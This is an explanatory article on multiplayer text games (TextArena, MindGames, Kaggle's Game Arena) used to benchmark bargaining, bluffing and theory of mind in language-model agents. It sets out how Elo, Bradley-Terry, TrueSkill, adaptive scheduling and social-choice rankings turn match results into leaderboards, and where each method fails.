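# Multiplayer text games as tests of negotiation, deception and theory of mind in language-model agents

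## What the games are and what they are meant to measure

In multiplayer text games, language-model agents play against one another in games of bargaining, betting, guessing or bluffing. An agent is a language model together with the prompt and code that let it take turns. Each agent receives a description of the situation and responds in text, and wins or loses by the rules of the game. Researchers run thousands of these games, rank the agents by their results, and treat the ranking as evidence of skills that written exams measure poorly, such as striking a deal, keeping up a lie or working out what someone else knows.

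Testing language-model agents with multiplayer text games is a recent practice. Clembench, from 2023, had five two-player games. GTBench followed in 2024 with ten two-player games, and GameBench with three two-player games and six for larger groups, according to *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). Other 2024 suites included bargaining. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) had pairs of models swap resources, split $100 and haggle over a sale, while *GAMEBoT* (2024) had them divide a pool of items without knowing what each item was worth to the other side. Most of the early suites ran their matches once and reported the outcome. TextArena, an open-source collection that had 74 games when its paper came out, added ongoing online play that outside agents could join. The organisers of MindGames, a four-game competition at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, then built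 it on TextArena.

### One turn of a text game

The software that runs a game, called the harness, keeps a complete record of the position, which no player sees in full. In two-player poker, for example, the record includes both hands. On each player's turn, the harness sends the model the part of the record that this player may know, usually with the rules and the play so far. The harness then finds the move in the model's reply, which must follow a set format, checks it against the rules, updates the record and goes on to whoever acts next. It gives a reward only when the game ends, commonly +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, so a clever offer on the third turn affects the reward only by changing the result.

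*MINDGAMES* (2026), the organisers' account of the competition, defines the loop formally. At turn $t$ the harness holds a state $s_t$, and a function $I(s_t)$ determines which players must act. Player $i$ sees only an observation $\Omega_i(s_t)$. The player can reply with any text string in the set $A$, but only those in a much smaller subset $\bar{A}_i(s_t)$ are legal moves. The harness uses the state and the players' combined moves $a_t$ to produce the next state, $s_{t+1} \sim T(s_t, a_t)$. When the game reaches a final state, the harness gives each player a reward $R_i(s_{\text{final}})$.

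The difference between $A$ and $\bar{A}_i$ causes a good deal of trouble. Suppose the prompt gives a player 20 units to divide among fields A, B and C. The reply "[A7 B7 C6]" is a legal move. "[A10 B10 C5]" is illegal because it uses 25 units, and a paragraph of reasoning without the bracketed format doesn't count as a move. The effect of a bad reply depends on the game. In the MindGames version of this game, two bad replies in a row lose the match. In the competition's prisoner's dilemma, the harness silently replaces a bad reply with "cooperate", and in its word game, an illegal clue ends the game immediately. A game that ends because of an illegal or unreadable move is called a forfeit.

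Many agents also reason in writing before they move. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which trains models on such games, has the model put its reasoning and its move in separate marked blocks, and the harness passes on only the move. Without that separation, agents can reveal their private reasoning in the public chat. *MINDGAMES* describes mafia players who exposed their teammates this way.

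### The recurring games

The simplest bargaining game is TextArena's SimpleNegotiation. Two players each hold some wheat, wood, sheep, brick and ore, see what a unit of each is worth to them, and have ten turns in total to trade for a more valuable stock. They can talk freely and attach formal offers. In a starting position that *MEMO* (2026) reprints, a sheep is worth 18 to the player, a brick 27 and an ore 38. The sample offer in the prompt gives 3 sheep and 2 ore for 5 brick and 2 sheep, so this player would give up goods worth 130 and receive goods worth 171. The partner also gains if it values ore highly enough and brick little enough. The surplus is the two players' combined gain compared with no deal.

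Guertler and colleagues describe SimpleNegotiation as a game about reaching mutually beneficial agreements, but Liu and colleagues score it as zero-sum, with one player's reward always the negative of the other's. Two players who both profit from a trade therefore cannot both earn a positive reward, and the scoring favours outdoing the partner over increasing the players' combined gain.

Kuhn poker is a poker game small enough to solve completely. The deck has a king, a queen and a jack. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card, and the third card stays hidden. Either player may bet one more chip if nobody has bet yet, and the other must then match the bet or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. In perfect play, the second player bluffs with the jack one time in three after a check, and calls a bet with the queen one time in three. When both players play perfectly, the first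 loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. The game is meant to test bluffing and judgement under uncertainty, though an agent could bluff perfectly by following a table of frequencies, without considering its opponent.

In Colonel Blotto, which goes back to the mathematician Émile Borel in 1921, two players each secretly divide 20 units among three fields. The larger force takes each field, and whoever takes two fields wins the round. The MindGames version lasts nine rounds. No single split is best, because 7-7-6 beats 9-6-5, which beats 8-8-4, which beats 7-7-6. To win reliably, a player has to find a pattern in the opponent's past moves, which are the only evidence available because the two cannot talk.

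In the MindGames version of the three-player iterated prisoner's dilemma, each of the five rounds opens with a public message from every player. Each player then privately chooses whether to cooperate with or defect against each of the others. In each pair, both players get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Three players who always cooperate finish with 30 points each, but if one of them defects against both others in the last round, that player finishes with 34 and the others with 27. The highest total wins, and players tied at the top share the win, so much depends on whether players believe the promises made in the chat. The game is mixed-motive, meaning that players gain both from cooperating and from outdoing each other, and it is supposed to test how well they build trust and detect betrayal.

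In Codenames, two teams of two compete over a board of 25 words. Each team has a spymaster, who knows which words belong to which team, and an operative, who does not. The spymaster gives a one-word clue and a number, and the operative guesses up to one word more than that number. A team that picks the assassin, one of the words on the board, loses the game; otherwise the first team to find all its words wins. In one logged game, a spymaster gave the clue "metal" for three words, and the operative correctly guessed "brass" and then "plant". To give a good clue, the spymaster has to predict how the operative will interpret it without knowing which words belong to which team.

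Secret Mafia is a hidden-role game in which a small informed team hides among an uninformed majority. Two of the six players are mafia and know each other. The other four are a doctor, a detective and two ordinary villagers, who each know only their own role. At night the mafia choose a victim, the doctor may protect someone and the detective may investigate someone. During the day the survivors talk and vote one player out. The mafia win once they equal or outnumber the others, and the others win by removing both mafia. The mafia have to sustain a false story over several rounds, while the other players try to work out the truth from talk and votes.

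Designers label these games by the abilities they are meant to test, but do not always choose the same labels. TextArena gives each game up to five skill tags.

| Game | Tags in TextArena | Description elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleNegotiation | planning, theory of mind, bluffing, adaptability | Liu and colleagues: strategic optimization |
| Kuhn poker | planning, theory of mind, bluffing, uncertainty estimation | Liu and colleagues: probabilistic reasoning |
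| Colonel Blotto | not in the published list | *MINDGAMES*: opponent modelling |
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | planning, theory of mind, uncertainty estimation, adaptability (two-player version) | *MINDGAMES*: trust and betrayal |
| Codenames | theory of mind, pattern recognition, planning, logical reasoning, persuasion | *MINDGAMES*: collaborative inference |
| Secret Mafia | theory of mind, memory, bluffing, persuasion, adaptability | *MINDGAMES*: sustained deception |

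Guertler and colleagues compute a model's score for a skill as a weighted average of its ratings in the games tagged with that skill. A high "theory of mind" score therefore means that the model did well in games whose designers thought theory of mind would help, but it doesn't show whether theory of mind did help.

### The abilities, and what it takes to measure them

Negotiation is an agent's ability to reach agreement with a party whose interests partly conflict with its own, on terms better than no deal. It involves both finding a deal with a large total gain and securing a share of that gain, and an agent may be good at only one of these.

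Deception means causing, or trying to cause, another player to believe something the speaker thinks is false. An agent that loses track of the game and names the wrong player as dead is therefore not deceiving anyone. An agent can also deceive by making a true statement chosen to mislead. A record of wins and losses does not distinguish these cases.

*MINDGAMES* defines theory of mind as the capacity to attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to others and to act on those attributions. The requirement to act is the main reason for using games, since a player gains nothing by working out what an opponent believes and then ignoring it. It also makes theory of mind hard to isolate, because an agent may make the right move for some other reason, such as following the frequency table in Kuhn poker.

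Psychologists met this difficulty long ago with traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Their term for what a good test needs is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply the idea to language-model benchmarks and break it into parts, of which four matter most here. Suppose that an agent has a high rating for theory of mind:

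- Content validity is coverage. The games would have to draw on all the important aspects of theory of mind, and a set made up of betting games would miss cooperation with a partner who knows less.
- Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same ability. Agents that do well at Codenames should also do well on different tests of reasoning about beliefs.
- Discriminant validity is distinctness from other abilities. If the ranking merely reproduced a ranking by general reasoning, or by skill at following formats, the name "theory of mind" would add nothing.
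- Predictive validity concerns later or outside performance. The rating should help to forecast how the agent treats other parties when it is not playing a game.

Papers that introduce benchmarks often give no evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the articles reviewed, 53% offered evidence of construct validity, 35% compared their results with another benchmark for a similar ability, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores. The reviewers also warn that a required output format can be a challenge in itself, and they recommend allowing retries and testing separately whether a model can follow the format. This problem can arise on every turn of a text game. Guertler and colleagues say that their own preliminary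 rankings depend on both how well a model plays and how well it understands the rules and format.

### Why games rather than fixed questions

The older test of theory of mind in language models, the false-belief story, comes from developmental psychology. A character puts an object in one place and leaves, someone else moves it, and the model must say where the character will look on returning. To answer correctly, the model has to keep the character's outdated belief separate from the facts. *MINDGAMES* cites earlier studies in which models passed the standard versions of these stories but failed after minor changes, which suggests that some of the passes came from familiar wording. A story also does not change in response to the agent, whereas in a game the other players react, and the agent has to revise its view of them while they revise theirs.

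Fixed question sets on any subject have two further weaknesses. First, once the leading models score close to 100%, the test no longer separates them, and Guertler and colleagues expect that people may soon be unable to write hard enough questions. Second, questions and answers on the internet leak into training data. Bean and colleagues found that 38% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which raises that risk.

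Head-to-head play gives relative scores, which have no ceiling, so enough matches will show any difference in strength between two agents. Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two model answers, already used relative scores, but it depends on human judges, with their costs and biases, and on subjects where people can still tell which answer is better. In a game, the rules determine the result. Games only partly solve the problem of test material leaking into training data. Each match is different, but the rules and much of the strategy of the well-known games are in print, and the full solution of Kuhn poker has been public since 1950.

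A relative score is meaningful only for a given pool of opponents. In Colonel Blotto, for example, an agent that always sends 7-7-6 would win every round in a pool of agents that send 9-6-5 and lose every round in a pool that sends 8-8-4. The MindGames competition had one division for small open models and another without a size limit, and *MINDGAMES* treats comparisons between the two as only a rough guide, partly because their agents met different opponents. An agent's rating can also fall within a single pool over time because newcomers are stronger. TextArena includes human players, listed collectively as "Humanity", who provide a point of reference, but this shifts depending on who is playing.

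Finishing first doesn't show that an agent negotiates well in absolute terms, because its rivals may all be poor negotiators. Chess programs can be compared with human champions, but of an AI that is superhuman at negotiation, Guertler said in IBM Research's *Can LLMs learn social skills by playing games?* (2025), "We don't even know what that would look like." In small games where the best possible play or the largest possible surplus is known, an agent's result can be compared with that optimum instead of with its rivals' results.

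## How game results become a rating

Few text games have a known best outcome, so arenas usually turn their records of wins and losses into one number per agent, its rating. The common methods use a formula that gives the chance of one agent beating another from their two ratings, then find the ratings that best fit the recorded results.

### Elo and Bradley–Terry

Arpad Elo developed his rating system for chess in 1959, and the World Chess Federation adopted it in 1970. In the version most people now use, the chance that player $i$ beats player $j$ depends only on the difference between their ratings:

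$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

Two players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises the stronger player's chance to 64%, and a lead of 200 raises it to 76%. For a lead of 430 points, the exponent is −1.075 and $10^{-1.075}$ is about 0.084, so the stronger player's chance is 1/1.084, or about 92%. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change none of these predictions, so a rating of 1,500 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the other players' ratings.

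After each game, both ratings move towards the result:

$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + K\,(y - P)$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the size of the step. With $K = 24$, the 92% favourite gains 1.9 points for winning and loses 22.1 for losing. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction.

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, has the same curve in different units. Each player has a positive strength $\gamma$, and

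$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}, \qquad R_i = 400 \log_{10} \gamma_i$$

A lead of 430 Elo points is a strength ratio of about 11.9 to 1, which again gives 92%. In practice, Elo and Bradley–Terry are different ways of fitting the curve. Elo ratings are updated after each game, so the final numbers depend partly on the order of the games. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the results at once and finds the strengths that make them most probable, so the order has no effect. If one agent has won nine of ten games against another and there are no other results, the best-fitting ratio is 9 to 1, or 382 points. If it has won all ten, the best-fitting ratio is infinite, so practical versions add a small penalty that pulls the strengths together.

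Basic Elo has two limitations that matter for text games. It does not measure how uncertain a rating is, and it covers only two-player games.

### TrueSkill

In 2006, Herbrich, Minka and Graepel published *TrueSkill*, which describes a rating system that fills both gaps. They built it for Microsoft's Xbox Live, where people play in teams and in free-for-alls. Guertler and colleagues chose it for TextArena because it handles teams, varying numbers of players and newcomers, and because it reached reliable estimates faster than Elo in their own experiments. The MindGames competition also uses it.

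TrueSkill represents a player's skill $s_i$ as a bell curve, $N(\mu_i, \sigma_i^2)$, where the mean $\mu_i$ is the best estimate of the skill and $\sigma_i$ is the uncertainty about it. The player's performance varies around that skill from game to game, $p_i \sim N(s_i, \beta^2)$, and the player with the higher performance wins. A larger $\beta$ means more luck in a single result. If both skills were known exactly, a player whose skill was higher by $\beta$ would win 76% of the time, about the same as a player with a 200-point Elo lead.

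TrueSkill treats a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances. For a match with many players or teams, it treats the finishing order as a chain of comparisons. If four players finish first to fourth, it infers that the first outperformed the second, the second the third, and the third the fourth. A draw means two neighbouring performances lay within a small margin of each other. Because evidence about the second player also affects the estimates for the first and third, the algorithm passes revised estimates back and forth along the chain until they stop changing.

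For two players and no draws, the update has a short form. Let $w$ be the winner and $l$ the loser, and let $\phi$ and $\Phi$ be the density and the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. Then compute

$$c^2 = 2\beta^2 + \sigma_w^2 + \sigma_l^2, \qquad t = \frac{\mu_w - \mu_l}{c}, \qquad V = \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)}, \qquad W = V\,(V + t)$$

and change the estimates to

$$\mu_w \leftarrow \mu_w + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{c}\,V, \qquad \mu_l \leftarrow \mu_l - \frac{\sigma_l^2}{c}\,V, \qquad \sigma_i^2 \leftarrow \sigma_i^2\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_i^2}{c^2}\,W\right)$$

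The number $t$ is the winner's rating lead before the match, divided by the total uncertainty in the result. When the favourite wins, $t$ is positive and $V$ is small, so the ratings change little. An upset makes $t$ negative and $V$ large, so the ratings change more. The factor $\sigma_i^2$ makes an uncertain rating move further than a settled one.

Suppose A and B are new agents, each with the usual starting values $\mu = 25$ and $\sigma = 25/3$, and $\beta = 25/6$. Then $c^2$ is 173.6 and $c$ is 13.18. Since the means are equal, $t = 0$, $V = 0.798$ and $W = 0.637$. If A wins, its mean rises by $69.4/13.18 \times 0.798$, or 4.2 points, to about 29.2, and B's mean falls by the same amount to about 20.8. Each variance shrinks by a quarter, so $\sigma$ falls from 8.33 to 7.19. The table also shows a rematch that B wins.

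| | A's $\mu$ | B's $\mu$ | $\sigma$ of each | A's $\mu - 3\sigma$ | B's $\mu - 3\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any match | 25.0 | 25.0 | 8.33 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| After A beats B | 29.2 | 20.8 | 7.19 | 7.6 | −0.8 |
| After B wins the rematch | 23.5 | 26.5 | 6.08 | 5.2 | 8.3 |

After one win each, the evidence for the two agents is the same, but B is three points ahead. TrueSkill summarises the evidence from each match as a new bell curve and then discards the result, and this approximation favours the most recent winner. The bias does little harm with human players, whose skill changes anyway, and Herbrich and colleagues allow for such change by increasing $\sigma$ slightly between games. With a language model whose weights stay fixed, the three points come only from the order of play, though the effect fades as matches accumulate.

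The last two columns of the table show the cautious score $\mu - 3\sigma$, which Xbox Live displayed to players. A new agent scores 0 even though the best estimate of its skill is 25. A veteran with $\mu = 22$ and $\sigma = 1$ scores 19, far above agent A's 7.6 after its first win, although A's estimated skill is seven points higher. This keeps lucky beginners off the top of the table. But the score also rises as an agent plays more games, even if it wins no more than it loses, which is why both agents are above zero after the rematch. Comparing agents by this score therefore requires that they have all played enough games. In its final stage, *MINDGAMES* required at least 50 games per agent in Secret Mafia and 30 in each of the other three games.

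Herbrich and colleagues compared how well TrueSkill and Elo predicted results in thousands of matches from a test version of the shooting game Halo 2. TrueSkill picked the wrong winner in 32.4% of one-on-one games, and Elo in 33.2%. The difference was larger when each system had to predict the games that the other considered closest, with TrueSkill wrong 30.8% of the time and Elo 40.6%.

### When one number cannot describe the agents

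All three methods place the agents on a line. If A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A must be stronger than C. Colonel Blotto, where no single split is best, doesn't work like that. Take three agents that always divide their 20 units in the same way:

- (7,7,6) beats (11,4,5), because it takes the second and third fields.
- (11,4,5) beats (10,10,0), because it takes the first and third.
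- (10,10,0) beats (7,7,6), because it takes the first and second.

Suppose agent A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. If each pair plays equally often, every agent wins half its games, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same rating. These ratings give each agent a 50% chance of winning every match, when the true chance is always either 0 or 100%. More matches wouldn't help, since equal ratings already fit the results as well as any three ratings can.

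An uneven schedule makes the ratings worse. Suppose (7,7,6) plays (11,4,5) 30 times, (11,4,5) plays (10,10,0) 30 times, and (10,10,0) plays (7,7,6) only 10 times. The fit now puts (7,7,6) first, 158 Elo points above (11,4,5) and 316 above (10,10,0). It gives (7,7,6) an 86% chance of beating (10,10,0), even though (10,10,0) won all 10 of their games.

Real agents vary their play, so their cycles will be weaker than this one, but uneven strengths are common enough to show up in large tournaments. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, rate language models on ten games in their Game Arena. In the first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating, 247 and 243, which predicts an even match. Opus 5 won 54 of their 68 games of checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and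 Boxes and Lines of Action. GPT-5.6 Sol won all eight of their chess games and won the poker by 118 matches to 82. It also won eight bargaining games to Opus 5's two, with twelve draws, a difference that can't be seen in the overall ratings.

### Adding up a team

TrueSkill adds up the skills of a team's members, so two players with skills of 35 and 15 count as equal to two players with 25 each. This is reasonable in a game where each member contributes separately to a total. In Secret Mafia, a mafia player who accidentally reveals a partner's role may lose the game for both, however well the partner lies. The team's strength then depends more on its weakest member than on the sum of its members' skills.

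The loss also lowers the partner's rating. TrueSkill lowers each team member's mean in proportion to its own uncertainty squared, $\sigma_i^2$. If a newcomer with $\sigma = 8.33$ and a veteran with $\sigma = 2$ lose together, the newcomer's mean falls about 17 times as far, regardless of which one made the mistake. Over many games with randomly chosen partners, the careless player will be on losing teams more often than the others, and its rating will fall. Identifying a weak player this way takes far more games than in two-player matches, and it fails if the same agents are repeatedly put on the same team.

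Herbrich and colleagues probably saw this themselves in Halo 2 games between small teams, where TrueSkill was poor at predicting which matches would be close. They suspected that the sum rule was the cause, because most of those games were Capture the Flag, where one player's run can decide the result.

Teams of unequal size are also a problem because TrueSkill adds up the ratings of each team's members. If a harness enters Secret Mafia's sides of four and two as teams of newcomers, their totals are 100 and 50, and TrueSkill gives the larger side a 98.6% chance of winning. Every mafia win would then count as a huge upset. An arena can avoid this by entering six separate players, with the winners tied for first and the losers tied for last, but then the rating no longer accounts for who played with whom.

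Game Arena uses a simpler method for its two team games, filling both places on a team with copies of one model so that the team's result can be credited to that model. The rating therefore measures only how well a model works with itself. A clue-giver in the Codenames-like game may do well because its partner has the same associations, but do badly when paired with a different model.

### What happens to the score

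Elo, Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill use only who won or the finishing order. Winning a bargaining game by one point therefore counts as much as winning by 50. Game Arena's poker matches last 100 hands, but each match counts as a single win, loss or draw in the rating.

Leaving out the margin makes it possible to combine results from different games, since points in poker and points in bargaining have no common unit but a win is a win in both. It also removes any reason to run up the score against a weak opponent. In negotiation, however, the size of the gain is most of what a reader wants to know. If the result depends only on which player has the higher payoff, two agents that fail to agree and get nothing have drawn, and so have two agents that find an excellent deal and share it equally. *Score-Based Bayesian Skill Learning*, by Guo, Sanner and colleagues, extends TrueSkill to learn from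 match scores. This recovers how far one side was ahead, but a difference between two scores still leaves out how much the players gained together.

### The pool and the schedule

A rating can depend heavily on who else is playing. If nine more copies of (11,4,5) join the three Blotto agents and everyone plays everyone, (7,7,6) finishes first with ten wins in eleven matches, and (10,10,0) finishes last with one. Yet (10,10,0) still beats (7,7,6) every time they play. Near-copies are likely in a competition such as MindGames, where 76 teams submitted 944 agents.

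An agent can also raise its rating by choosing its opponents. If the Elo formula were exactly right, choosing weak opponents would not help, because the many small gains and the few large losses would cancel out. The expected change per game is $K(q - P)$, where $q$ is the true chance of winning and $P$ the predicted one. Suppose the formula predicts 92% but the agent wins 99%, perhaps because its opponents often forfeit with illegal moves. With $K = 24$ it gains about 1.7 points per game on average, and it keeps gaining until its opponents' ratings have fallen far enough to correct the prediction. Herbrich and colleagues saw people on Xbox Live protect or raise their ratings by picking opponents carefully, ceasing to play and cheating. *MINDGAMES* reports total reward next to TrueSkill because any rating is sensitive to the schedule and to what counts as a result.

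Game Arena provides a rare measurement of how much ratings depend on the pool of models, because 15 of its models stayed unchanged while the pool grew from 23 models to 39. Plomecka and colleagues held the average rating of those 15 constant, so any change in a model's rating is relative to that group. GPT-5.5 fell from 311 to 284, and GPT-5.4 mini rose from 62 to 81. The ranking in this pool was much more stable than the ratings, with only two of the 105 pairs among the 15 models changing places.

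Changing the harness affected ratings more than changing the opponents did. Eight other models re-entered with a revised harness, and their ratings rose by 21 to 101 points, with Claude Opus 4.6 gaining the most. The new opponents may explain some of that rise, but none of the 15 unchanged models gained as much as 20 points.

### Rating models that do not change

Elo and TrueSkill suit human players, who improve, get tired and choose when to play. The strength of a fixed version of a language model does not change, so its first match is as informative as its latest, and the organisers can choose its opponents. Plomecka and colleagues therefore keep every result and regularly refit a Bradley–Terry model to all of them. If two agents have played only each other and won once each, this model gives them equal ratings regardless of who won last.

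The harder problem is cost, because each new model adds a match-up with every existing one. Game Arena sets a target number of matches for each pair in each game, then cuts the target once it is clear which model is stronger. It does this separately for each game, about every four minutes. The first step is to fit the log-strengths $\theta_i = \ln \gamma_i$ to the finished matches. The fit also yields a matrix $C$ of approximate variances and covariances. From these comes the confidence that the pair is in the right order:

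$$q_{ij} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|\hat\theta_i - \hat\theta_j|}{\sqrt{C_{ii} + C_{jj} - 2C_{ij}}}\right)$$

The denominator is the standard error of the difference in strength. If the two models are level, $q_{ij}$ is 0.5, and if the difference is 2.33 standard errors, it is 0.99. Up to 0.95 the target $T$ stays as it was. Above that it shrinks:

$$T_{ij}^{\text{eff}} = \left\lfloor (1 - x^3)\,T \right\rfloor, \qquad x = 20\,(q_{ij} - 0.95)$$

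A confidence of 0.98 reduces a target of 100 matches to 78, and a confidence of 0.99 reduces it to 48. Once a pair has played that many, the scheduler stops adding matches, but it resumes if later results lower the confidence. Because moving first can be an advantage, most games have a target of 20 matches for each order of play, or 40 per pair. The scheduler also runs both orders from the same random starting position.

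As intended, pairs of models within 40 Elo points of each other used most of their allowed matches (95.6%), while pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5%. By 11 November 2026, Game Arena had run 147,015 matches, 61.7% fewer than the 384,200 needed to play every scheduled pair to its limit. This cut the cost from $3.81 million to $1.44 million.

The figure is affected by an error in the two team games. The software recorded each two-against-two match as four separate results, so it underestimated the uncertainty and stopped pairs too early. The other eight games did not have this error and saved 61.9%. If the team games had saved nothing, the saving over all ten would still be 53.3%. The limits were also chosen for practical reasons, without a statistical calculation, and lower limits would have made the saving smaller.

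Plomecka and colleagues tested whether the scheduler could save matches without changing the ranking, using records from an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played a full schedule of 6,120 matches. Replayed on those records, the scheduler used an average of 1,462 matches and put 98.9% of pairs in the same order as the full tournament. Spreading the same number of matches evenly gave 97.9%. The scheduler also found the same top five every time, while the even spread did so 54.5% of the time. It was no better at estimating rating gaps, with a typical error of 36 Elo points against 34 for the even spread.

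Chess is a favourable case because the confidence formula assumes that agents can be ranked in a single order of strength. The formula uses results against shared opponents as well as direct matches, so it can quickly settle which of two agents is stronger. In the lopsided Blotto record of 30, 30 and 10 games, (10,10,0) won all ten of its games against (7,7,6). Yet the formula gives a confidence of about 0.9999 that (7,7,6) is stronger, and the scheduler would arrange no more matches between them. If each pair had started with the same number of games, the three ratings would have stayed level and the scheduler would have kept every pair open, so the mistake requires both a cycle and an uneven history.

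### One leaderboard from ten games

To combine the games, Plomecka and colleagues fit a single Bradley–Terry model to all the results. They weight each result in game $g$ by $1/N_g$, where $N_g$ is the number of results from that game, so that each game has the same total influence. Without the weights, poker (29,932 matches) would count more than three times as much as chess (8,838).

Bootstrapping measures the uncertainty in the ratings. For each pair of models in each game, a program draws a new set of matches at random from the recorded ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The program then refits the whole leaderboard, and it repeats both steps 500 times. The middle 95% of a model's ratings forms its interval, which is about 14 Elo points wide on average. In the November leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 424 and Gemini 4 Argon second with 361, well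 outside each other's intervals. Further down, many neighbouring models have overlapping intervals, and only 11 of the 38 pairs of neighbours in the table are clearly separated.

These intervals cover only luck in the matches played. GPT-5.5's rating fell 27 points when the pool grew, about twice the width of its interval. The scheduler's choice of opponents is another source of error. In a simulation in the same paper, the researchers removed each of the top three models and let the scheduler bring it back. Each model's rating settled 61 to 71 points below the original because the scheduler had concentrated the matches on close opponents, which pulled the rating towards the middle. The choice of opponents matters because one strength per model doesn't describe all ten games. The gap between two models averages 235 Elo points within a single game, compared with 92 on the combined scale. The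 63 points between Carbon and Argon correspond to a 59% chance of winning, whereas their chess ratings imply 83%.

Weighting every game equally also affects what the rating measures. Five of the ten games are board games in which both players see everything and nobody needs to talk, and bargaining has a tenth of the weight. A model could therefore rise substantially on this leaderboard without improving at the social skills that text games are supposed to test.

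### Rankings that allow for cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a method called Nash averaging in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). It starts with a table $A$ in which $A_{ij}$ is positive if agent $i$ tends to beat agent $j$, and $A_{ji} = -A_{ij}$. Imagine two people who each secretly choose an agent to play for them. The method finds the mixture $p$ of agents that no single agent beats on average. If there are several such mixtures, it takes the most even one. An agent's score is its average result against that mixture:

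$$n_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,p_j$$

For the three Blotto agents, with +1 for a sure win and −1 for a sure loss, the mixture gives each agent a weight of one third, and each scores 0. A fourth agent that sends (20,0,0) loses to (11,4,5) and (7,7,6) and draws with (10,10,0), so it scores −2/3 and ranks below the three agents in the cycle, which stay level. Adding copies of an agent does not change the scores. If there are ten copies of (11,4,5), they share its one-third weight, so (7,7,6) no longer gains from their number.

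Nash averaging doesn't rank the top agents, because every agent in the mixture scores exactly 0. It also ignores results against agents outside the mixture, which wastes much of the data. The scores can be unstable too. Suppose that two agents beat everyone else and one of them beats the other 51% of the time. The mixture then consists of that one agent, and everybody's score depends only on results against it. A few different results could make the other agent the whole mixture instead. The method also needs an estimate for every pair of agents, which an adaptive scheduler is designed to avoid collecting.

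In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), Lanctot and colleagues instead treat each game or task as a voter that ranks the agents, and then apply a voting rule. Only the order within each game counts, so poker chips and bargaining points don't need a common scale. The rule they favour, maximal lotteries, compares each pair of agents by how many voters prefer one to the other, and returns a probabilistic mixture of agents when the majorities form a cycle. A later, related method, Soft Condorcet Optimization, gives the agents ratings that contradict as few of the votes as possible. Plomecka and colleagues cite a comparison in which Elo was a reliable baseline but Soft Condorcet Optimization did better on real data from Atari video games.

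A vote records the order of the agents but not the margin, so a game in which A barely beats B counts as much as one in which A crushes B. Unlike an Elo gap, the result also doesn't give the probability of winning the next match. And every voting rule has its own oddities. Suppose three games rank A first, B second and C third, and two rank B first, C second and A third. A beats B in three of the five games, but by average rank B wins, with 1.6 against 1.8 for A. If C is removed, A wins, even though C never finished ahead of B.

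The choice of rating rule may not matter much for general-purpose models. When Plomecka and colleagues replaced their fit with average rank per game, 23 of the 741 pairs of models changed order, and the same five models stayed in the top five. The five other rules they tried each changed the order of between 20 and 31 pairs. But all these rules used results from the same ten games, so their agreement doesn't show that the games were well chosen.

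## Open arenas in which many agents play one another

An arena's ratings depend on which games the organisers choose and which agents they let in. TextArena has a large collection of games and lets almost anyone enter. In Kaggle's Game Arena, the organisers pick both the games and the models. The MindGames competition had four games, outside entrants and a controlled final stage. Its organisers later examined how far forfeits had distorted the rankings.

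### TextArena and its skill tags

TextArena, a collection of 74 text games, was already online when the paper about it came out in April 2025. Sixteen of the games are for one player, 47 for two and 11 for larger groups. People can play against hosted models on a website or connect their own agents. By then, Guertler and colleagues had rated 283 models online, including 64 hosted by the site. They set no formal conditions for entry and only ask people to give variants of the same model different names. Whoever visits the site and plays is counted under a shared entry called "Humanity".

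The site also scores each model on ten skills. Games carry weighted skill tags, and a model's score for a skill is the weighted average of its ratings in the games with that tag. Suppose only two games had the bluffing tag, Kuhn poker with a weight of 0.4 and a negotiation game with a weight of 0.2. A model rated 30 in the first and 24 in the second would score (0.4 × 30 + 0.2 × 24)/0.6, or 28, for bluffing, even if it had never bluffed.

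The profile's validity therefore depends on the tags, and Guertler and colleagues do not explain how they chose the tags or set the weights. They also report no test of whether models rank in a similar order across games with the same tag, which would be the simplest evidence that the tag reflects a common skill. At least one tag is hard to defend. GuessWho, in which the player asks yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden character, is listed as a single-player game, but its first tag is theory of mind. The game requires careful elimination, but there is no opponent or partner whose beliefs the player has to work out.

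The scores also overlap. Kuhn poker, SimpleNegotiation and Secret Mafia all have tags for both bluffing and theory of mind, so a model that improves at poker scores higher on both. Guertler and colleagues also note that some reasoning models reveal their cards or roles during play. Such a model would get a low bluffing score for failing to keep its reasoning private, even if it could otherwise bluff well.

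### Game Arena's ten games

Game Arena started with chess. In February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*, Google DeepMind and Kaggle added poker and Werewolf, a hidden-role game much like Mafia. At the time, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top places in all the rankings. Werewolf was also meant for security research, to test without real-world consequences whether models can detect manipulation.

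By November 2026 the arena's combined leaderboard covered ten games, but not Werewolf. Plomecka and colleagues do not explain why, though they list games with more parties and mixed motives as future work. Werewolf may be missing because the rating method turns every match into a result between two models, while a game of Werewolf usually has several different models playing.

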